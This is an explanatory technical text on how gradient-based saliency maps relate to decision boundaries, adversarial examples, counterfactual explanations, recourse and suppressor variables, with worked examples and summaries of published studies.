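### Taking gradients at the boundary

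The gradient at the input may not match the boundary, so one can look for the nearest boundary point and compute the gradient there. Wang and colleagues call this the boundary-based saliency map. Their other proposal, boundary-based Integrated Gradients, uses the nearest boundary point as the baseline, so it averages gradients only over the regions between the boundary and the input.

For the margin of the two-region network at the origin, the boundary-based saliency map is $(1, -4)$, the exact normal to the boundary. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients gives about $(0.18, 0.82)$. These entries add up to 1, the margin at the origin, because the margin at the baseline is zero. The method attributes 82 percent of the margin to $x_2$, whose entry in the plain gradient is zero.

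Finding the exact nearest boundary point of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general. Wang and colleagues ran several attacks that search for adversarial examples and kept the closest example found. Their maps therefore describe a nearby boundary point that may not be the nearest.

Their definition also differentiates the logit of the original class instead of the margin. For the classifier with logits $5x_1 + x_2$ and $5x_1 - x_2$, it would return $(5, 1)$ even on the boundary. So their comparison of plain and boundary-based saliency maps measured how much a logit's gradient changes on the way to the boundary, which isn't quite the same as how closely that gradient aligns with the boundary's normal.

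They made this comparison on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. On 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average distance between the two gradient vectors was 59.96 for an ordinary network and 1.23 for an adversarially trained one. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, it was 8.48 for the ordinary network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained ones. The distance between two vectors also shrinks when both get shorter, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the improvement comes from a smaller angle between them.

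The next test used boxes people had drawn around the objects in ImageNet photographs. The table gives the overlap between the box and the area with positive scores, and the share of the scores that fell inside the box. Higher is better on both measures.

| Explanation | Overlap, ordinary network | Share in box, ordinary network | Overlap, adversarially trained | Share in box, adversarially trained |
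|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Boundary-based saliency map | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

Boundary-based Integrated Gradients did best overall, although SmoothGrad was about as good on the share of scores in the ordinary network. The boundary-based saliency map did no better than the plain gradient. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single boundary segment is not enough and that an explanation should include more of the nearby segments. Another possible reason is that the boxes mark where the object is, which may have little to do with the normal to the nearest boundary. In an ordinary network, the nearest boundary point is typically an adversarial example that looks just like the original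 photograph. Many of the boxes also miss relevant objects or include too much else, according to an earlier version of the paper (Wang et al., 2021).

They also checked whether images whose gradients agree more with the boundary have better localisation. In the ordinary ImageNet network, photographs whose plain gradient was closer to the boundary-based one tended to have better plain maps, with a correlation of 0.40 for the overlap and 0.46 for the share in the box. But the correlation was $-0.19$ for a measure of how many of the pixels inside the box have positive scores. These results moderately support the idea that gradients mark objects better when they match the nearby boundary, but the support depends on how the maps are scored.

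### Measured distance and curvature

Researchers can measure how far away the boundary is and how sharply it bends. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) chose 100 CIFAR-10 test images that an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 both classified correctly. For each image, an optimiser searched for the shortest change that made the network misclassify it. The optimiser then repeated the search, requiring each new change to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until it had 50 directions. They then picked 100 random directions between these and located the boundary along each by repeatedly halving the interval that contained it.

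The next table shows each network's accuracy when it has to withstand changes up to a given length in the closest direction. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Length of change | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 86.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 36.3% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 2.7% |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over them, alters each by slightly more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. The ordinary network's decision boundary is almost always less than 0.25 from the image.

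The boundary is also close in many other directions. In the tenth direction, changes of up to 0.25 still cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 10.5 percent. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions. They take this as evidence that adversarial examples are not isolated points and do not lie behind narrow spikes in the boundary.

If the boundary with one rival class were a flat plane, the shortest route to it would run along its normal, and no direction perpendicular to that normal would reach it. Nine rival classes with flat boundaries could therefore account for at most nine mutually perpendicular directions, assuming an exact search. The optimiser found 50 such directions for every image, which suggests that the boundary bends around the image, although the searches were approximate. If so, even if a gradient gives the correct normal,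 it describes only one of many short routes across the boundary.

To measure curvature, the team trained networks with smooth units instead of ReLUs, because a ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. They measured the principal curvatures of the surface where the correct class's logit equals another class's. A curvature is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the surface in a given direction, so a flat surface has a curvature of zero. Using 50 images, they measured these curvatures at boundary points near adversarial examples and at others between pairs of test images.

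Every boundary point had directions in which the surface bent towards the image and directions in which it bent away. The average curvature was higher near adversarial examples than between test images, and adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places. The boundary bent more in the directions found by the optimiser than in random ones. Adversarial training also had a smaller effect in random directions, so sampling only those would underestimate it. A smaller test on a larger network, with 10 images and 8 directions for each, gave largely the same results.

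Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier curvature formulas were wrong because they fail on a sphere, where every curvature should be one divided by the radius. This seems too harsh on one formula from 2016. Its reported error is exactly what results from counting an extra curvature of zero in the direction perpendicular to the surface, and the other curvatures it gives for the sphere are correct.

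Even when a boundary is flat, the gradient at inputs away from it may not be normal to it, as the margin $x_2 e^{x_1}$ shows. The flattening is more persuasive when combined with the comparison by Wang and colleagues. Both teams used ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10 from the same public library, with adversarial training against changes of length up to 0.5. The boundary is several times farther from the image in the adversarially trained network, but the logit gradient changes about 49 times less between the image and the boundary. Part of this reduction must come from shorter gradients, since for a given margin a greater distance goes with a shorter gradient.

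### Rewriting an explanation without changing the prediction

If gradients can change this much over a short distance, someone can exploit this sensitivity. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to photographs that left the network's output almost the same but made the explanation match a picture of their choice. In one example, the explanation map for a photograph of a dog matched that of a cat. In another, the map contained text saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

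They found the altered image $x'$ by gradient descent on

$$\|h(x') - h_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the explanation, $g$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ sets how much weight the output receives. Gradient descent on this expression needs the derivative of the explanation, which for a plain gradient means the network's second derivatives. In a ReLU network, these are zero inside every linear region. The team therefore replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus,

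$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big),$$

which comes closer to the ReLU as $\beta$ increases. After the search, they tested the altered image on the original network.

The experiment covered six explanation methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, with 100 ImageNet photographs for each. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. Three other network architectures gave comparable results. The searches were deliberate and took hundreds or thousands of steps per image, so they show that images with misleading explanations exist close to ordinary photographs, but not that accidental changes such as camera noise would produce one.

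The gradient is perpendicular to the level set of the winning class's score, so a short move along a sharply bent level set can turn the gradient a long way without changing the score. On a circle of radius $r$, moving a distance $s$ turns the normal by $s/r$ radians. Dombrowski and colleagues prove the general version for softplus networks whose gradient doesn't become too small. When the gradient is scaled to length 1, its change is at most the largest curvature of the level set times the distance travelled along it. The curvature is at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the network's weights.

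In a ReLU network the bending is abrupt and happens only at the faces between linear regions. The two-region network has a margin of exactly 1 at both $(0, 0.49)$ and $(0.04, 0.51)$. These points are less than 0.05 apart, but the gradient is $(1, 0)$ at the first and $(1, -4)$ at the second, a turn of 76 degrees. Each gradient is correct at its own point, but neither describes the whole neighbourhood well.

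The theorem also suggests a defence, which is to compute the explanation with softplus units and a small $\beta$ while leaving the classifier unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a $\beta$ around 1 worked well. As they lowered $\beta$, the map of a manipulated image returned to that of the original, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explanation were much less successful. SmoothGrad had a similar effect. For a network with a single layer, they prove that using softplus is the same as averaging the ReLU network's gradients over approximately normal noise. In deeper networks, the two methods only give maps that look alike. Softplus needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

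In the two-region network, replacing the ReLU with softplus ($\beta = 1$) changes the gradient at the origin from $(1, 0)$ to about $(1, -1.51)$. The new gradient better indicates that $x_2$ matters nearby. But the network that makes the prediction still uses the ReLU, and a small change in $x_2$ at the origin does not affect its output.

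## Does the gradient tell a user how to change an input?

For a small enough change, it does. The gradient points in the direction that raises the score fastest, and the opposite direction lowers it fastest. Chemists routinely modify promising drug compounds to improve their properties, and Baehrens and colleagues hoped that gradients would help chemists choose which modifications to try.

But someone who wants a different answer may need a large change, and it has to be one they can make and would recognise as relevant. They also need to see the gradient's signs, which most saliency maps leave out.

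### Where to change, but not which way

Baehrens and colleagues explained a classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species using the length and width of its petals and sepals. Petal size mattered most for both of the other species. To be classified as versicolor, *Iris setosa* would need larger petals and *Iris virginica* would need smaller ones. A map of absolute values would highlight the petals for both species without showing whether they should be larger or smaller.

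With photographs, the missing signs leave many more possibilities. If a saliency map highlights ten pixels equally, there are 1,024 combinations of lightening or darkening each one, and only one raises the score fastest.

Some scores lose the direction even before anyone takes an absolute value. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, find a point on the decision boundary, subtract it from the input and multiply each difference by the gradient at the boundary point. They call the size of each product the importance of that input. For the lender's approved applicant, the differences are $(0.6, -0.8)$ and the margin's gradient is $(3, -4)$, so the products are 1.8 and 3.2. They add up to the margin of 5, but both are positive, so they don't show that income should go up and debt should go down. The differences keep their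 signs, and Zhuang and colleagues treat them as the explanation of the decision.

### The fastest change depends on how one measures change

If $g$ is the gradient and $\delta$ is a small change to the input, the score rises by about $g \cdot \delta$. To find the change that raises the score most, one has to limit the size of $\delta$, and different limits give different answers.

If the total length of the change can be at most $\epsilon$, the best change is $\epsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$, which is parallel to the gradient. It raises the score by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. If instead each coordinate can change by at most $\epsilon$, the best change is

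$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(g_i), \qquad \text{with a rise of } \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

Under a per-pixel limit, every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the full amount, however small its gradient is. This step depends only on the signs of the gradient. A saliency map shows only the sizes, so it gives the user almost nothing they need.

If the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the best step puts everything into the coordinate with the largest gradient.

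Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who earns 20,000 dollars and owes 30,000. The margin is $-5$, and its gradient is $(3, -4)$ as before. The table gives the smallest change that brings this applicant to the boundary under each measure.

| What the applicant keeps small | Income | Debt | Sum of changes | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total length of the change | +$6,000 | −$8,000 | $14,000 | $8,000 |
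| Largest single change | +$7,143 | −$7,143 | $14,286 | $7,143 |
| Sum of the changes | none | −$12,500 | $12,500 | $12,500 |

All of these recommendations come from the same gradient, and they are exact because the classifier is linear. The best one depends on which changes the applicant finds difficult.

Units also affect the answer. Suppose the lender records both income and debt in dollars. The gradient of the margin is $(0.0003, -0.0004)$, and debt has the larger entry. If the lender instead records income in thousands of dollars, the gradient becomes $(0.3, -0.0004)$, and income appears 750 times as influential as debt. Every applicant still gets the same decision, but the shortest path to the boundary in these mixed units would have the refused applicant earn 16,667 dollars more and reduce the debt by two cents.

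If the length of a change $\delta$ is $\sqrt{\delta^{T} M \delta}$ for some positive definite matrix $M$, the steepest direction is $M^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the gradient. This is the plain gradient's direction when $M$ is the identity matrix, which treats one unit of every input as an equally large change. That is reasonable for two neighbouring pixels, but there is no natural way to decide how many dollars of income equal a year of age.

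### Small changes to many pixels

In a photograph, the steepest step is usually an adversarial example. Take a linear score with 150,528 inputs, one for each colour value in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and let the mean absolute weight be 0.01. Now change every colour value by 1/255, or one brightness step, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The score rises by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

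A change to an image that no one would notice can raise the score by 5.9. If the score is the margin between two classes, that rise can take the probability of one of them from 5 percent to 95 percent.

The effect is large because all the small contributions have the same sign. If the changes were the same size but had random signs, most of the contributions would cancel. With weights that all have a size of 0.01, the typical effect would be about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller. A classifier can therefore tolerate much random noise and still misclassify an input that someone has changed by following the gradient.

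Goodfellow and colleagues used this linear argument to explain why adversarial examples exist. Freiesleben (2020) surveys the debate in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* and notes that later researchers disputed this explanation, arguing that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient. Another explanation is that the boundary is tilted and passes close to real images, just outside the region that realistic data occupy.

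The number of inputs may also help explain why the digits that Baehrens and colleagues edited gained visible strokes. Their images had only 256 pixels. With the same mean weight of 0.01, changing each pixel by 1/255 would raise a linear score by only 0.01, and raising the score by 5.9 would require changing every pixel by more than twice its full brightness range. The comparison is rough because a classifier with fewer inputs usually has larger weights.

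### Searching for an altered input

A counterfactual explanation gives the user a specific altered input that would have received a different prediction, such as "if your income had been 5,000 dollars higher, the bank would have approved the loan". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations to help people affected by automated decisions understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The user doesn't need to know how the model works.

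To find the altered input $x'$ for an original input $x$, they solve

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $f$ is the model's output, $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ is a measure of distance. In practice, an optimiser finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, then increases $\lambda$ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. The optimiser still uses gradients, but it computes them at many points along the way, and the user sees only where the search ended. Starting it from several random points can give several counterfactuals for the same person.

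The distance $d$ has to settle how much a change in one variable counts against a change in another. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute changes after dividing each by the variable's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the variable typically varies in the data:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}.$$

A variable that varies a lot can then change more for the same penalty. Adding absolute changes also tends to leave most variables unchanged, as it did for the refused applicant, which makes the result easier to communicate.

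They tested several distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), law school entrance exam score and race. For each student, they asked what would have to be different for the predicted grade to be average. The table shows the answers for two white students, student A with an above-average prediction and student B with a below-average one.

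| Distance | Student A: GPA | Student A: exam | Student B: GPA | Student B: exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 3.1 | 39.0 | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes in raw units | 1.5 | 38.4 | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 3.0 | 34.0 | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.1 | 34.0 | 2.7 | 34.9 |

When distance is measured in raw units, a change of one exam point counts as much as a change of one grade point, although exam scores vary far more. The search therefore mostly changes the GPA and gives student B an impossible value of 8.4. With the same network and the recommended distance, the search changes only the exam score for both students.

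The search also gave race fractional and negative values, although the data contain only 0 for white and 1 for black. When Wachter and colleagues allowed only these two values, the counterfactuals for both black students in their examples changed the student's race to white. Students can't make this change, but it shows that the network's predictions depend on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged, however, doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

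### When a counterfactual is an adversarial example

Wachter and colleagues call the output of DeepFool, the algorithm that repeats the gradient step, "a counterfactual by a different name". The main difference they saw from their own search was in the distance used, since attacks on image classifiers tend to make small changes to many variables rather than large changes to a few.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how close the two are. They put the weight $\lambda$ on the distance instead of the target and assumed a linear score with weights $w$. With squared distance, the counterfactual search then changes the input by

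$$\delta = (s - f(x))\,(w w^{T} + \lambda I)^{-1} w = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lambda + \|w\|^2}\, w,$$

where $s$ is the target score. For a target of zero, as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, this becomes exactly the DeepFool step. Pawelczyk and colleagues state that the two agree at a particular nonzero $\lambda$, but this seems to be a slip, since by their own formula any positive $\lambda$ leaves the score short of the target. For the refused applicant, $\lambda = 1$ gives a change of about $(0.58, -0.77)$, which leaves the margin at $-0.19$ and the loan still refused.

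They also compared the methods on real data. For each person, they ranked the input variables by how much a counterfactual method changed them, did the same for an attack, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings. For a neural network trained on records of defendants released on bail, the correlation between the gradient-based counterfactuals and the DeepFool attack was 0.97. For a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, it was 0.93.

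These methods solve nearly the same problem with the same distance, so their agreement isn't surprising. A more informative comparison uses a counterfactual method that searches through the inputs an autoencoder can produce. An autoencoder compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs it, so its outputs tend to resemble real data. For the same two neural networks, this method's correlation with DeepFool was only 0.65 and 0.63, but its correlation with an attack that also uses a generative model was 1.00 and 0.98. So restricting the search to realistic inputs mattered more than whether the researchers called the method an explanation or an attack.

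Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in what the changes mean to a person. A person can make sense of a change in income but not of a list of changes to thousands of pixel values, even if both alter the classifier's answer. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent.

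Freiesleben disagrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally the same. He argues that an adversarial example has to be misclassified, but a counterfactual doesn't. If a classifier of handwritten digits never made a mistake, there would still be a closest image to a given 3 that it classified as a 9, and this image would be a genuine 9. The classifier would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. He adds that a counterfactual should be as close to the original as possible, while an attack can succeed with a larger change, though he considers this difference smaller. An alternative that isn't the closest may include changes that play no part in the decision. For example, it might change an applicant's gender along with their income, and the applicant would wrongly conclude that gender mattered.

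The misclassification criterion works well for digits, where people agree on the correct label. It is harder to apply to loans, because it isn't always clear which applications deserve approval. Freiesleben's example is an applicant who gets a loan by falsely listing two more pets on the form. The criterion still explains why a gradient can't distinguish a helpful edit from a deceptive one. The difference depends on whether the altered image really shows a 9, and a derivative of the classifier's score doesn't contain that information.

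### Making the change visible in an image

For images, researchers therefore bias the search towards realistic changes. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) defines a visual counterfactual as the smallest semantically meaningful change that achieves the desired output. Some of the earlier methods it surveys restrict the permitted edits, and others use a generative model to keep the result close to real images.

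Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) use a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps, in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. The classifier guides these steps towards the target class. Penalising distance from the original image and starting the process partway through keep the edits small. The method was designed for any classifier of ImageNet photographs, whereas earlier methods worked only for adversarially trained networks or a few classes, or left unrealistic artefacts.

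Even with a diffusion model, guidance from the classifier alone could produce changes with no visible meaning. Augustin and colleagues prevent this by using a second, adversarially trained network to constrain the direction of the edits. The second network makes the resulting images harder to interpret. If an edited dog gains a longer snout, the classifier may respond to snouts, but the snout's shape may come as much from the diffusion model or the second network as from the classifier. The edit shows one realistic change that would be enough to alter the prediction, but not that the classifier used every visible part of that change.

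It is also hard to say which of these methods works best. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) note in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* that evaluation procedures vary widely and often consist of inspecting individual examples or running small user studies. They propose a common quantitative framework and use it to compare design choices in diffusion-based methods.

Zhuang and colleagues get visible changes in another way, by measuring distance inside the network. They use an invertible network, which can reconstruct an input exactly, up to rounding, from its internal features. The final classification is linear in those features, so they can move an input straight to the nearest boundary point in feature space and convert the result back into an image. In their handwritten-digit examples, an 8 loses its left half on the way to becoming a 3, and a 7 gains a line at the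 bottom on the way to becoming a 2. The nearest boundary point in feature space needn't be the nearest in pixels, which may be why the edits look like pen strokes rather than noise. The few published examples are all simple digits, so they don't show that the same would happen with photographs.

### Changes that a person can make

A person has recourse if they can change a decision about them by altering something they control. Even a realistic change may be impossible for them to make. An applicant can't become younger, and most people can't double their income in a month. A partial derivative also holds every other input fixed, but paying off a debt may require working more hours, which changes income too. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out such causal links because building an accurate causal model and explaining it to the public would be very difficult.

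*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) defines the inputs a person can reach as those within a distance $\delta$ of their current input that also satisfy a set of constraints. The constraints might fix some variables, limit how many can change or allow a variable to move in only one direction. An explanation provides recourse if it points towards a reachable input with a good enough outcome, whenever there is one. This requirement is lenient because the explanation needs to give only a direction, not an amount.

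A plain gradient can fail to show a user how to change an input. For example, an automatic check might accept a portrait only if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background is large enough. If the two averages are equal, the check rejects the photograph and the gradient is zero at every pixel. The gradient map is then blank, although the user could fix the problem by darkening the background. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients give the same blank map.

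Fokkema and colleagues prove that the difficulty is more general. People might reasonably expect two nearly identical applicants to receive similar advice, so the explanation should vary continuously with the input. They show that, under mild conditions, there is a continuous model for which no explanation method can both be continuous and always provide recourse.

To illustrate the proof, suppose the score is $x^2$, and a user wants to raise it by at least 1 but can change $x$ by at most 2. Moving right works if $x$ is at least $-0.75$, and moving left works if $x$ is at most $0.75$. The explanation must therefore be negative below $-0.75$ and positive above $0.75$. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though moving either way would work. For the gradient, $2x$, this happens at $x = 0$.

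This result applies to all explanations that give a single direction, including counterfactuals. A counterfactual provides recourse by definition if the search finds the closest acceptable input, so it loses continuity, and two people on either side of a dividing line may get completely different advice. Fokkema and colleagues think that recourse should take priority, and suggest giving people several options. They also prove that recourse and continuity don't conflict if the set of acceptable inputs is convex and there are no other constraints. Linear classifiers such as the lender's satisfy this condition, but most neural networks probably don't.

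### A theorem about complete attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a different negative result, which people could easily mistake for a result about gradients in general. It applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions $\phi_j$ always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline:

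$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of baseline inputs, which may be the training data or a single black image. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, the attribution for each input depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients is both complete and linear, and so is SHAP, which averages the effect of including an input over many combinations of the other inputs. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

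The theorem is about a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near the input, such as whether raising an income would raise or lower the score. Two further assumptions are necessary. Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour in that neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition for piecewise linear behaviour. The conclusion is that

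$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where each term is the user's worst-case chance of being right under one of the two behaviours. Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin achieves one half on both, so no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee anything better.

Complete attribution methods can give two models the same attribution even when the same small change to the input moves their scores in opposite directions. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. One model is $f(t) = 2t$. Another rises from 0 to 3 as $t$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls with a slope of $-2$, so its value at 1 is also 2. With one input variable, every complete method gives both models the attribution $2 - 0 = 2$. But raising the input slightly increases the first model's score and decreases the second's. The gradients at the input, 2 and $-2$, give the correct direction for each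 model.

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the plain gradient can be used to tell whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in an input. How small the changes must be depends on the model. The score $Kx^2$ has a gradient of zero at $x = 0$ however large $K$ is, so no single neighbourhood works for every model, although their formal statement seems to suggest that one does.

This impossibility theorem is a worst-case result, showing that misleading models exist but not that training tends to produce them. The team therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. One task was to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and the other was to identify the inputs to which the output was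 most sensitive.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. The image result is surprising for plain gradients, which should be most accurate for a small change to one pixel. The researchers mention that in smaller neighbourhoods the output sometimes didn't change at all because of limited numerical precision, so the effect of a single pixel may have been too small to measure reliably. The experiment didn't test coordinated changes to many pixels, which are what an adversarial step makes.

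Their alternative is to change the input many times and record the outputs. If the model's output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect at least 90 percent of the cases in which changing ten pixels by 5 percent alters the output by more than 1 percent, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method isn't practical for whole images. But a user with a particular edit in mind needs only one evaluation to test it.

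### What people do with the maps

Studies with human participants have mostly tested whether explanations help people predict or judge a classifier's answers. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues ran online experiments with 1,150 participants, who studied a classifier's answers alongside heatmaps and then predicted its answers for new images. The heatmaps helped much more in some of the three scenarios than in others. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested four explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations made participants more inclined to trust the classifier even when it was wrong, and weren't enough for them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Neither study had participants edit an image to change the classifier's answer.

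## Why can an input that carries no information about the class get a large gradient?

A large gradient doesn't show that an input has something to do with the class, even for a linear classifier that never makes a mistake. People often assume that it does. For example, a doctor may conclude that a disease affects a blood test because the classifier that diagnoses the disease is very sensitive to that test.

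### Cancelling shared noise

Suppose the class is a number $z$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a classifier has to work it out from two measurements:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Here $d$ is standard normal noise, independent of $z$. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses this example to discuss recordings of brain activity. One sensor picks up the brain's response and a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the disturbance.

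A classifier that uses only $x_1$ can predict the sign of $z$ correctly 84 percent of the time. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ can do no better than guess. But subtracting one measurement from the other gives the right answer every time:

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = (z + d) - d = z.$$

The gradient of $f$ is $(1, -1)$ at every input, so $x_2$ gets as large a gradient as $x_1$. This gradient accurately describes the decision boundary, since it is normal to the line $x_1 = x_2$. The classifier is also perfect, so even an ideal classifier's gradient can highlight uninformative inputs unless we make further assumptions about the noise.

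Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the class by itself, but it helps a classifier cancel noise in another input. Its value determines the class once we know $x_1$. For example, when $x_1$ is 1.5, $z$ is $+1$ if $x_2$ is 0.5 and $-1$ if $x_2$ is 2.5. *cc-Shapley* (2026) relates this to collider bias, in which two independent causes become related once we know the value of their common effect.

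*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a physiological marker for it differs between the sexes. An accurate classifier subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level, so its output depends on sex. A doctor who sees this may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

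A suppressor can even get the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the average of $x_1$ is 1.5 in one class and $-1.5$ in the other, while the average of $x_2$ is zero in both. The noise in $x_1$ tends to be $-2$ times the noise in $x_2$, so adding $2x_2$ to $x_1$ cancels much of it. The best linear classifier therefore has weights proportional to $(1, 2)$. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for $x_1$ and 0.04 for $x_2$.

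### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish two vectors that people tend to confuse, the filter and the pattern. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data. A pattern describes how strongly, and with which sign, that signal shows up in each input. The gradient of a linear classifier is its filter.

To find the pattern that belongs to a filter $w$, they write the inputs as a multiple of the classifier's output plus a remainder:

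$$x = a\,f(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad f(x) = w^{T}x.$$

The vector $a$ is the pattern. They require the remainder $\varepsilon$ to be uncorrelated with the output, so that $a$ accounts for everything in the inputs that varies linearly with it. Taking the covariance of both sides with $f$ then removes $\varepsilon$ and leaves

$$\text{Cov}(x, f) = a\,\text{Var}(f), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{\text{Cov}(x, f)}{\text{Var}(f)} = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{w^{T}\Sigma_x w},$$

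where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Haufe and colleagues prove that this is the only solution.

In the worked example, $z$ has a variance of 1. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of $d$. The variance of $x_1$ is then $1 + \sigma^2$, and both the variance of $x_2$ and the covariance of the two inputs are $\sigma^2$. This gives

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \\ \sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

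The output also has a variance of 1, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$ however strong the noise is. This is correct, because only $x_1$ varies with the class. The remainder is $(d, d)$, the noise that both inputs share.

The filter looks so different because it must respond to the signal while being perpendicular to $(1, 1)$, the direction in which the noise moves the inputs. If the inputs were uncorrelated, each entry of the pattern would be the corresponding weight times that input's variance, up to a common factor, so an entry would be zero exactly when its weight was zero. Haufe and colleagues say that real brain recordings hardly ever meet this condition. Brain researchers use the correction. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, for example, computes the covariance between each connection in the brain and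 the predicted score instead of interpreting the weights directly.

The pattern can't come from the classifier alone. Suppose the measurements were instead

$$x_1 = d, \qquad x_2 = d - z.$$

The perfect classifier is still $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, with the same gradient at every point. But now $x_2$ carries all the information about the class, $x_1$ is the suppressor, and the pattern is $(0, -1)$. An explanation computed only from the classifier and one point must be the same in both cases, so it can give the suppressor zero in both only by giving zero to both inputs. Identifying the suppressor requires looking at the data.

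### Patterns in deep networks

A deep network has no single weight vector, but each of its units computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) therefore estimates a pattern for every unit. For a unit with inputs $x$, weights $w$ and output $y = w^{T}x$ before the ReLU, the simplest estimate is again $\text{Cov}(x, y)/\text{Var}(y)$.

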